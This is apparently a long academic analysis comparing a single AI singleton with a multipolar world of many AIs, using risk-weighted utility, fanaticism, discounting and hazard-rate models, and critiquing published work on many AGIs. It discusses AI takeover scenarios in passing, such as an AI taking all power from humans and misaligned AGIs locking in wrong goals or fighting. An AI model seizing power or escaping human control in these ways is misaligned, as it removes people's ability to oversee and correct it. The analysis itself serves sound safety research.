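Pettigrew's long miserable future is the worst kind of lock-in, and a singleton is an obvious way to bring it about. A tyranny can last a billion years only if somebody has the power to maintain it, and nobody in a multipolar world can overrule the rest. On his reasoning, a cautious person should therefore care much more about the chance of a cruel singleton than about the chance of one that merely wastes the future.

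With the baseline's numbers, the chance of misery has to be sizeable for a singleton to look worse than immediate extinction. If ten percentage points of the singleton's 60 per cent chance of a wrong goal led to misery, worth −1, its expected value would be 0.40. Its score would be 0.10 at a k of 2 and −0.07 at a k of 3. If the chance of misery were only one percentage point, k would have to be above 18 for the singleton to score worse than extinction.

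Pettigrew gets his result with far less caution and a far smaller chance of misery because his happy future is so improbable. A power function shrinks small probabilities much more than large ones. If the happy future had a 50 per cent chance and the miserable one 0.5 per cent, the ratio would still be a hundred to one, but at a k of 1.5 their weights would be 0.35 and 0.0075, and preventing extinction would again be the better cause. The argument for extinction is therefore strongest for someone who thinks a wonderful future is almost out of reach. Its conclusion doesn't automatically apply for people who give a singleton a 40 per cent chance of a right goal.

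### Better ways to avoid misery

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very cautious person need not favour extinction. Someone who wants to make a long miserable future less likely could work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever one's attitude to risk, making good or middling futures more likely is better than making extinction more likely, if both reduce the chance of misery by the same amount. Pettigrew's own results partly support this reply. If both charities spend part of the money on improving whatever future there is, the one that prevents extinction quickly becomes the better choice at a k of 1.5. But for someone only slightly more cautious, with a k of 1.7, the charity that hastens extinction remains the better choice unless the improvement is large.

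They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction without increasing the risk of misery. Voluntary extinction would need everyone to stop having children. The other routes they can think of, such as great-power war or hastily built AI, might leave survivors in a much worse world. For example, an AI could take all power from humans without killing them and become the bad singleton that the cautious person was trying to avoid.

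This reply seems right, though incomplete, and it also applies to the choice between the two futures. A cautious person who fears a cruel singleton can try to prevent any singleton, but might do better to make sure that a singleton's mistakes would be harmless. Raising the worst outcome from −1 to 0 removes most of the cautious person's objection, even if the chance of getting the goal exactly right stays the same.

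### Whose caution should count

Pettigrew's extension to people who aren't cautious depends on respect for other people's attitudes to risk. Mogensen tests that idea with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the common preferences in Allais's lottery. One policy gives each of them the option they prefer, option B for Afryea and option C for Beom-seok. The other gives Afryea option A and Beom-seok option D. Whichever ticket comes up, both policies pay out the same two prizes, though possibly to different people. The policies are therefore equally good if we apply a cautious rule to the total, as Pettigrew proposes. But both people prefer the first policy, and Mogensen thinks anyone who truly respected their attitudes would choose it.

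He concludes that respect requires us to work out how good a policy is for each person, given their own attitude to risk, before combining the results. Someone who cares only about producing the best outcomes can't reason this way, because this method ranks one policy above another even when their outcomes would be equally good whatever happens. So the longtermists whom Pettigrew is addressing have no reason to accept it.

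Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw a different lesson from a similar case. They suggest that a person's preferences about risk don't reflect the person's interests, so we have little reason to defer to those preferences unless we are the person's elected representative or legal proxy. They explain the climber's duty to turn back by a more familiar principle, that we shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This principle also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

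Both papers argue that the idea fails when a choice affects who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's stable thirties, would be certain of a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Either choice would turn out to be wrong, because the first child's caution would favour having waited and the second child's love of risk would favour having gone ahead.

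Mogensen adds that a prospect has no defined value for a person who exists in only some of its outcomes, since we can't say how well off they are in the others. One could try to avoid this by working out each possible population's prospects separately and then combining them, but in his example this lowers an option's value from 6.67 to 4.56 when the only change is that one outcome gains an extra person with a life worth living.

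These objections matter here because a singleton and a multipolar world would contain almost entirely different people, and an AI that designs its own population could also choose how cautious they are. But the objections don't affect Pettigrew's argument about people who are cautious themselves. So k in the baseline has to represent the caution of whoever is making the comparison. Two people who disagree about k may both be reasonable, and no fact about future people can settle which of them is right.

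### The case for expected value

One argument for maximising expected value is that luck evens out over many choices. Wilkinson considers a donor who can pay either for an operation that is certain to cure one person of blindness or for lobbying that has a one-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. Lobbying cures 1.01 people on average, but a donor who squares the probabilities values it at only 0.01 cures and pays for the operation. But if the donor faces the same choice many times, the total number of people cured by lobbying becomes more predictable. With only 11 such choices, a donor following the same cautious rule prefers lobbying every time to paying for the operation every time.

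Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that Buchak's theory is no real alternative to the standard one, because people who consider their whole course of action, instead of each decision on its own, end up making approximately the same choices under both theories. The argument depends on an assumption about how decisions over time fit together. The version that Wilkinson examines assumes resolute choice, in which a person picks the best overall plan and sticks to it.

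Wilkinson proves that the two theories agree when one option has the higher expected value and the choice is repeated often enough. The number of repetitions needed depends on how cautious the person is. In the example, it is 55 if k is 4 and well over 1,000 if k is 5. Someone with square-root utility keeps choosing the operation until the number passes 2,540. A one-off choice can still be part of a long series of other risky choices, and Wilkinson shows that these too can push a cautious person towards maximising expected value. But for any finite series, some decisions have stakes too high for later ones to offset. He gives President Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons as an example of a high-stakes choice that nobody makes repeatedly.

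The long-run argument for maximising expected value relies on luck evening out over many comparable gambles, which hardly applies to the choice between a singleton and a multipolar world. A permanent lock-in happens once, and no later decision has comparable stakes. The many smaller gambles of a multipolar world don't even out either, because a single terminal catastrophe prevents all later gambles. The argument therefore gives good reasons to maximise expected value in everyday charity but very little reason to do so here.

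Wilkinson gives another argument for the same conclusion in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022). Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what it would be evidence of, including things it doesn't cause. He argues that anyone who accepts this theory must be risk-neutral in moral decisions, given some plausible assumptions about the world. The argument doesn't apply to the many philosophers who reject evidential decision theory in favour of causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes.

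A stronger argument for this comparison is that expected value keeps a person's choices consistent. Suppose someone holds option B in Allais's lottery, the certain $1 million, and would refuse to swap it for A. They then learn that the ticket is between 90 and 100. B still pays $1 million, but A now offers ten chances in eleven of $5 million. With the utilities used earlier, A is worth 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65 against 1 for B, so they want to swap. If the ticket had been between 1 and 89, A and B would have paid the same. They therefore refuse a swap they know they will want in every case where it makes a difference. They can avoid this inconsistency by sticking to the original plan, but then they must act against their new preference.

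Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a worse example on a cosmic scale. The civilisations on two planets have a 70 per cent chance of both becoming utopias and a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias. If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0, a person who squares the probabilities gives each planet's future a value of −2 and would rather it didn't happen. The person plans to end civilisation on their own planet either way, but if they wait, there is an even chance that new technology will let them end it on the other planet too. Waiting seems clearly better by the person's own standards, yet under the rule acting at once is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5.

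The rule gives this result because waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty. Adding it reduces the weight on utopia (from 0.49 to 0.12) more than the weight on dystopia (from 0.51 to 0.28). A cautious ruler could therefore refuse the power to prevent disasters. This is a serious objection to using risk-weighted utility to plan a long future, where much of the benefit of surviving comes from gaining new information and abilities.

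### Tiny chances of enormous value

The main objection to maximising expected value is that a minute chance of a vast prize can outweigh everything else. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000, which would certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The money could instead fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, and even if the $2,000 could save a billion people. Wilkinson calls a theory fanatical if, for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, there is a finite prize so large that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the guaranteed good.

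The same problem could decide the comparison between the two futures. The benchmark is only the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a few futures may be far better. If a multipolar world had a one-in-a-million chance of discovering something worth 100,000 times the benchmark, its expected value would rise by 0.1, to 0.57, which is higher than the singleton's. An equally speculative assumption about the singleton would reverse the ranking again. Nobody can estimate such probabilities, so a strict expected-value maximiser might have to favour whichever future is assigned the larger speculative payoff, weighted by its probability.

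Squaring the probabilities reduces that discovery's contribution to the score to a negligible 0.0000001. But a prize of 100 billion times the benchmark would again add 0.1, and for any fixed k, a large enough prize can outweigh the caution. Setting an upper limit on utility or ignoring very small probabilities altogether does prevent fanaticism.

Wilkinson argues that these remedies are worse than fanaticism. When people object that fanaticism is absurd, he replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

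He also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down trades that look very attractive. Suppose someone offers to make a prize a million times larger if you accept a 1 per cent cut in your chance of winning it. Most people would accept, and would accept again if the offer were repeated. After 1,000 such trades, a certain prize has become a chance of about one in 23,000 of winning a far larger one, and further trades can make the chance as small as you like. To avoid fanaticism, a person has to refuse at some point, even though each trade looks as good as the one before.

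Another of his objections is that people who reject fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. The fourth-root utility function, which put the multipolar world ahead by 0.803 to 0.801, has this problem. Suppose we apply it to the past and future together, and historians discover that the past contained as much value as the best feasible future would. The utilities become 1.104 for the singleton and 1.100 for the multipolar world, so the singleton now ranks higher. It's hard to see why which future we should hope for would depend on discoveries about the distant past. The philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell have criticised this argument, and Wilkinson defends its premises in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

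The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. He argues that sceptics about fanaticism should leave some gambles unranked rather than insist that the safe option is always better. In our comparison, neither future would then count as better when the verdict depends on a remote chance of an enormously good or bad outcome.

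Expected value may also be undefined. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022) discusses the Pasadena game, in which ever larger gains and losses have ever smaller probabilities. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, which can add up to any number depending on the order of the terms. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any prospect that includes even a small chance of playing it. Wilkinson argues that the expected total value of humanity's future is probably undefined too. If so, ordinary expected-value theory can't rank any two of our options.

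A suitable attitude to risk can make such prospects comparable, so even people who care only about total value have a reason to consider adopting one. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value theory so that it can compare them without risk aversion. The baseline avoids the problem only because it counts just a thousand years and keeps the value of every outcome between 0 and 1. Anyone who removes those limits to include the whole future will need either Wilkinson's extension or some risk aversion to say which world has the smaller loss.

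## Combining the choices and checking the result

So far we have mostly changed one assumption at a time and kept the rest of the baseline fixed. But anyone comparing the two futures has to make all of these choices together. The table below adds the changes one after another, keeping the earlier ones, and each addition reverses the verdict.

| Change | Singleton | Multipolar world | Better future |
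|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.52 | 0.47 | Singleton |
| A wrong lock-in is worth nothing | 0.40 | 0.47 | Multipolar |
| The same fragility applies to the many AIs | 0.40 | 0.24 | Singleton |
| The person squares the probabilities | 0.16 | 0.19 | Multipolar |
| The horizon is 10,000 years | 0.16 | 0.03 | Singleton |
| Value counts for 1 per cent less each year | 0.16 | 0.27 | Multipolar |

Setting s to zero removes the 0.12 that wrong goals added to the singleton's score. If each of the many AIs also has only a 40 per cent chance of a right goal, and value is proportional to resources, m falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the multipolar score halves. Squaring the probabilities then reduces the weight on the singleton's success from 40 to 16 per cent. The multipolar world loses only as much as it would if the terminal hazard doubled, because its many independent AIs make m almost certain. Over 10,000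 years, that hazard removes almost all of the multipolar world's value but doesn't change the singleton's score. Finally, discounting puts most of the weight on the first century or two, which most multipolar worlds survive.

The numbers from the fourth row on are risk-weighted scores, so the singleton's fall from 0.40 to 0.16 doesn't mean its future got worse. The last row is no more authoritative than the others, and someone who wanted a particular verdict could get it by choosing which row to stop at.

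### How the assumptions affect one another

The order of the changes affects how often the lead reverses, but not the final scores. If we start by discounting at 1 per cent, the multipolar world takes the lead by 0.57 to 0.52. Lengthening the horizon and treating wrong goals as worthless don't change that. Applying fragility to the many AIs then puts the singleton ahead by 0.40 to 0.29, and squaring the probabilities puts the multipolar world back ahead by 0.27 to 0.16, the same final scores as before. The same five changes now produce three reversals instead of five, so we can't tell how important an assumption is just from whether it reversed the verdict at one point in the sequence.

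In the last row, the multipolar world leads only with both caution and discounting. It loses by 0.03 to 0.16 without discounting and by 0.29 to 0.40 without caution. A higher discount rate wouldn't make up for the lack of caution, because even a multipolar world that is certain to survive is worth only 0.3 a year. The horizon decided the result in the fifth row but doesn't matter here, because at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year the scores are the same over 1,000 years.

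Whether the AIs make the same mistakes also matters in some rows but not others. In the third row, perfectly correlated errors would leave the multipolar score at 0.24, because correlation doesn't change expected values. In the fourth row, they would lower it from 0.19 to 0.08, putting the singleton ahead again. There would be a 40 per cent chance that every AI had the right goal and a 60 per cent chance that none did. A cautious person would therefore shrink the chance of success to 16 per cent, just as for the singleton, and then subtract the catastrophes as well. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that AI failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. Shared AI systems might then raise the terminal hazard too.

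Over a long enough period, there may be no break-even value. In the baseline, the singleton needs at least a 34 per cent chance of a right goal to match the multipolar world. Over 10,000 years, the multipolar world scores only 0.12, and the singleton would beat that even if its goal were certain to be wrong, because wrong goals still retain 0.2.

Thorstad found a similar interaction in a published estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined spending $250 billion to lower the risk of such catastrophes by 1 per cent. In one of their three models, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. Thorstad corrects the estimate by including other existential risks, which could still destroy the future that the spending protects, and by assuming that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century.

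| Existential risk from all causes, per century | After adding the other risks | After also limiting the effect to this century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 20 per cent | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

At the lower risk, the first correction makes no visible difference to the cost, and the second multiplies it by 100. At the higher risk, the first multiplies the cost by about 400, and the second by only five. For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

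### When the hazard is uncertain

When the hazard is uncertain, the multipolar world scores higher if we average its scores across the possible hazards than if we put the average hazard into the formula. For example, suppose the hazard h is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09 per century and stays constant for 10,000 years. With no discounting and the baseline's other inputs, the average hazard of 0.05 gives a score of M = 0.12. But M is 0.38 at the lower hazard and 0.07 at the higher one, for an average of 0.22.

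The second method is correct for someone who maximises expected value, because the dangerous worlds tend to end sooner. After 1,000 years, a surviving world has a 69 per cent chance of having the low hazard, and after 5,000 years, 98 per cent. The average hazard among the survivors therefore falls from 0.05 per century to 0.035 and then to 0.011. Someone who uses 0.05 throughout assumes that dangerous worlds still make up half the survivors long after most of them have ended.

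The mathematics is the same as for uncertain discount rates, and Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) also gives the speed at which the effective rate falls. If the possible rates are constant, the speed at any moment equals their variance, with each rate weighted by how much it still counts. In our example, the variance starts at 0.04², or 0.0016, so the effective hazard falls by about 0.0016 in the first century.

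Biologists and psychologists use the same idea to explain impatience. According to *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998), someone who faces a known, constant risk of losing a reward should discount it exponentially, but people in experiments behave as if the hazard fell with time. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives a formula for the case where the hazard rate is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of lasting until time t is then 1/(1 + kt). If k is 0.05 per century, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is one in six, compared with about one in 150 at a constant hazard of 0.05 per century.

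All this assumes that the hazard is unknown but persistent. If it changed at random between 0.01 and 0.09 every century, past survival would give no information about the next century's hazard, and M would be 0.12 after all. Weitzman likewise notes that his result holds approximately if rates return to their average very slowly.

A cautious person has to average the survival chances first and then square the result, because the squaring rule applies to the overall chance of reaching each century. In the example, this gives M = 0.10. Working out a cautious score for each hazard and averaging the two would wrongly give 0.15.

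Economists disagreed for some time about the equivalent step for money. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) describe two methods for handling an uncertain discount rate that look equally reasonable but give opposite results. They show that the methods agree once people plan their consumption optimally and adjust the probabilities for risk. This dispute doesn't affect the hazard, because the average of the survival chances is the probability of surviving.

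Uncertain inputs may also be related. Thorstad objects to models that estimate the size of the future and the risk of catastrophe separately, because a riskier future has fewer lives in it. In our comparison, a violent multipolar world would probably be both less pleasant and more likely to end. Suppose there is an even chance of a peaceful world, worth 0.8 a year with a hazard of 0.01 per century, and a violent one, worth 0.4 a year with a hazard of 0.09 per century. Over 1,000 years, M is 0.51. Multiplying the average value by the average chance of survival would give 0.48, which is too low because the better world also tends to last longer.

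### Five faults to look for

**Fragility on one side only.** In an analysis with this fault, a small error in the goal ruins the singleton but leaves the multipolar world's value unchanged, as in the second row of the chain. A reviewer can ask what the multipolar world would be worth if every AI in it had the singleton's wrong goal. If the answer is much more than the singleton's world, the analysis needs a reason for the difference, such as trade or later correction.

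**The hazard is counted twice** when the discount rate includes an allowance for catastrophe and the formula also includes h. Readers can spot this error because the reasons given for the discount rate will include extinction or disaster. For example, someone who rejects pure time preference might still borrow the 1 per cent that the Green Book allows for catastrophe. They would get M = 0.57 and prefer the multipolar world, although their own views imply M = 0.47 and a preference for the singleton.

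It is a mistake to compare the best singleton with the average multipolar world. This comparison assumes the singleton is benevolent and leaves out how likely that is. A benevolent singleton scores 1 on our scale, while the average multipolar world scores 0.47. But a multipolar world with good goals and no catastrophes would also score 1, and the averages for the two futures differ by only 0.05. The opposite mistake is to compare a peaceful balance of power with the average singleton.

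**An unstated zero point.** We score extinction as 0, but an author could instead give that score to a wrong lock-in. If they move every outcome to the new scale, extinction becomes −0.25, the singleton scores 0.40 and the multipolar world 0.34, so the ranking stays the same. If they score a wrong lock-in as 0 but also leave extinction at 0, the multipolar world leads by 0.47 to 0.40. The sign of this problem is a single word, such as "catastrophe" or "unsafe", used for outcomes that may differ greatly in value.

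**Recoverable disasters that also raise the terminal hazard.** An author may assume that civilisation always recovers, and so set the loss from recoverable disasters to zero and leave h unchanged. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that a disaster is not existential only if, within some stated period, humans survive, enough of civilisation's capacity remains or can be restored, and people keep or can regain meaningful control. A reviewer can ask what share of the supposedly recoverable disasters would fail at least one of these tests. If one in ten would, h doubles to 0.10. Those disasters should then be removed from c to avoid counting them twice, and M comes to 0.39.

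### How to report a result

A single pair of scores leaves out most of what a reader needs. Tarsney's 2019 draft, *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, is a better model. It compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health today. The result depends mainly on the yearly rate of events that would cancel the long-term benefit, such as a later extinction, or another civilisation that would have taken our place anyway. Tarsney leaves that rate open, and for the other inputs he mostly chooses values that count against the long-term option. He then gives the long-term option's value at rates from one in ten to one in 100 million, and reports the rate at which the two options are equally good.

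In the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), that break-even rate is about 0.000135 a year, and it would fall only to 0.000133 if people began to settle space 500 years later. The speed of settlement matters far more than the starting date. When Thorstad assumes that each colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out settlers, the break-even rate falls almost tenfold.

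Each row of the next table changes one input to our baseline and keeps the others fixed. We invented both the baseline and the ranges. A positive lead means that the singleton scores higher.

| Input | Kind of question | Range | Break-even | Singleton's lead across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right goal (p) | Factual and ethical | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.34 | −0.11 to +0.21 |
| Value under a wrong goal (s) | Factual and ethical | 0 to 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.07 to +0.23 |
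| Multipolar value (m) | Factual and ethical | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.88 | +0.22 to −0.01 |
| Loss from recoverable disasters (c) | Factual and ethical | 0 to 0.5 | 0.17 | −0.11 to +0.21 |
| Terminal hazard per century (h) | Mainly factual | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.029 | −0.05 to +0.14 |
| Horizon (T) | Mainly ethical | 100 to 10,000 years | 590 years | −0.07 to +0.40 |
| Discount rate per year (r) | Ethical | 0 to 1% | 0.27% | +0.05 to −0.05 |
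| Caution (k) | Attitude to risk | 1 to 2.6 | 1.3 | +0.05 to −0.06 |

Every range here includes a reversal because we put the baseline close to the break-even point. With real estimates, some ranges probably wouldn't include one, and people could stop arguing about those inputs unless a change elsewhere in the model moved the break-even value.

Half of the inputs mix questions of fact with questions of value. To separate them, an author can first describe in ordinary terms what each AI would do and how people would live, and then score that description on several moral views. A reader who disagrees can then tell whether the disagreement is about AI or ethics. The earlier scores for common-sense utopia illustrate how this could look.

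The hazard also needs a stated period. Thorstad warns against confusing the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over many. The baseline's 39 per cent chance of a terminal catastrophe covers ten centuries, and entering 0.39 as the rate for each century would give M = 0.15.

Break-even values can mislead readers who simply compare them with their best guess of the hazard. Tarsney calls it a mistake to rely on point estimates, since even a small chance of a very low rate can dominate the expected value. If a singleton scored only 0.20 over 10,000 years, the break-even hazard would be 0.028 per century. The average of 0.01 and 0.09 is 0.05, which is well above that and seems to favour the singleton. Yet the multipolar world's score, averaged over those two hazards, is 0.22, higher than the singleton's 0.20. A good report therefore gives the averaged scores as well as the break-even values.

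Tarsney also suggests measuring how much a verdict depends on extreme outcomes by removing equal shares of each option's best and worst outcomes until the ranking changes. In the baseline, removing the best and worst 9 per cent is enough to put the multipolar world ahead, by 0.504 to 0.502. The singleton's lead is therefore not robust, though it doesn't depend on a one-in-a-million chance.

### Checking a published comparison

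Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many AGIs to one on grounds of safety. They treat alignment evenly by assuming that every AGI has the same chance of sharing human values in both futures. They also compare the average single AGI with a typical population, without picking out a good example of either. They need to defend their claim that a minority of aligned AGIs can secure everyone's safety, and their assumption that the AGIs fail independently.

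The paper later notes that a more varied population of AGIs might be harder to align, because developers couldn't use the same method on all of them. In the earlier example with twenty AGIs, full independence raised the chance of having two allies from 10 to 61 per cent. If variety also halved each AGI's chance of being aligned, to 5 per cent, the chance of having two allies would still be 26 per cent. In this example, variety makes having two allies more likely unless it lowers each AGI's chance of being aligned below about 2.7 per cent.

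The comparison doesn't count the hazard twice, but it doesn't specify a hazard rate or a time horizon. We can still estimate how much of the conflict that worries Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein it would take to make a single AGI the safer gamble. Suppose a safe year counts as 1 and any other year as 0, and the multipolar world has its 61 per cent chance of a safe start. A single AGI, with its 10 per cent chance of permanent safety, does equally well if the terminal hazard in the multipolar world is about 0.6 per century over 1,000 years, 0.06 over 10,000 years or 0.006 over 100,000 years. On these assumptions, their preference for the multipolar world is quite secure over 1,000 years, but over 100,000 years it requires that world to be very peaceful.

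Other parts of the paper give some reason to expect conflict. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their models that AGIs won't avoid fighting by striking bargains. To defend this assumption, they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that war can be rational if the two sides have private information and a reason to lie about it, or if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions hold for rival AGIs. If so, it's less clear that humans could gain influence by joining coalitions, which also depend on deals. But the models can't be used to set a value for h, because they treat the contest as a single round in which an AGI that completes its defence is safe from every later attack.

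The zero point is the least clear part. In a footnote, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count both extinction and extreme suffering among the threats, without saying how much worse one is than the other. They also don't distinguish wars that people recover from and wars that they don't. A reader who fears suffering more than extinction would need to know which future is more likely to produce suffering, and they don't address that in the safety argument. They say that humanity would be "prudentially rational" to prefer many AGIs, so their standard is what is good for humans, which leaves out any value in the AGIs' own lives.

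They say that encouraging more AGI projects would make a multipolar outcome more likely, but would also make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AGIs, or to detect and disable them in time. They therefore accept that this policy might not make people safer overall, even if they are right that many AGIs are safer than one.
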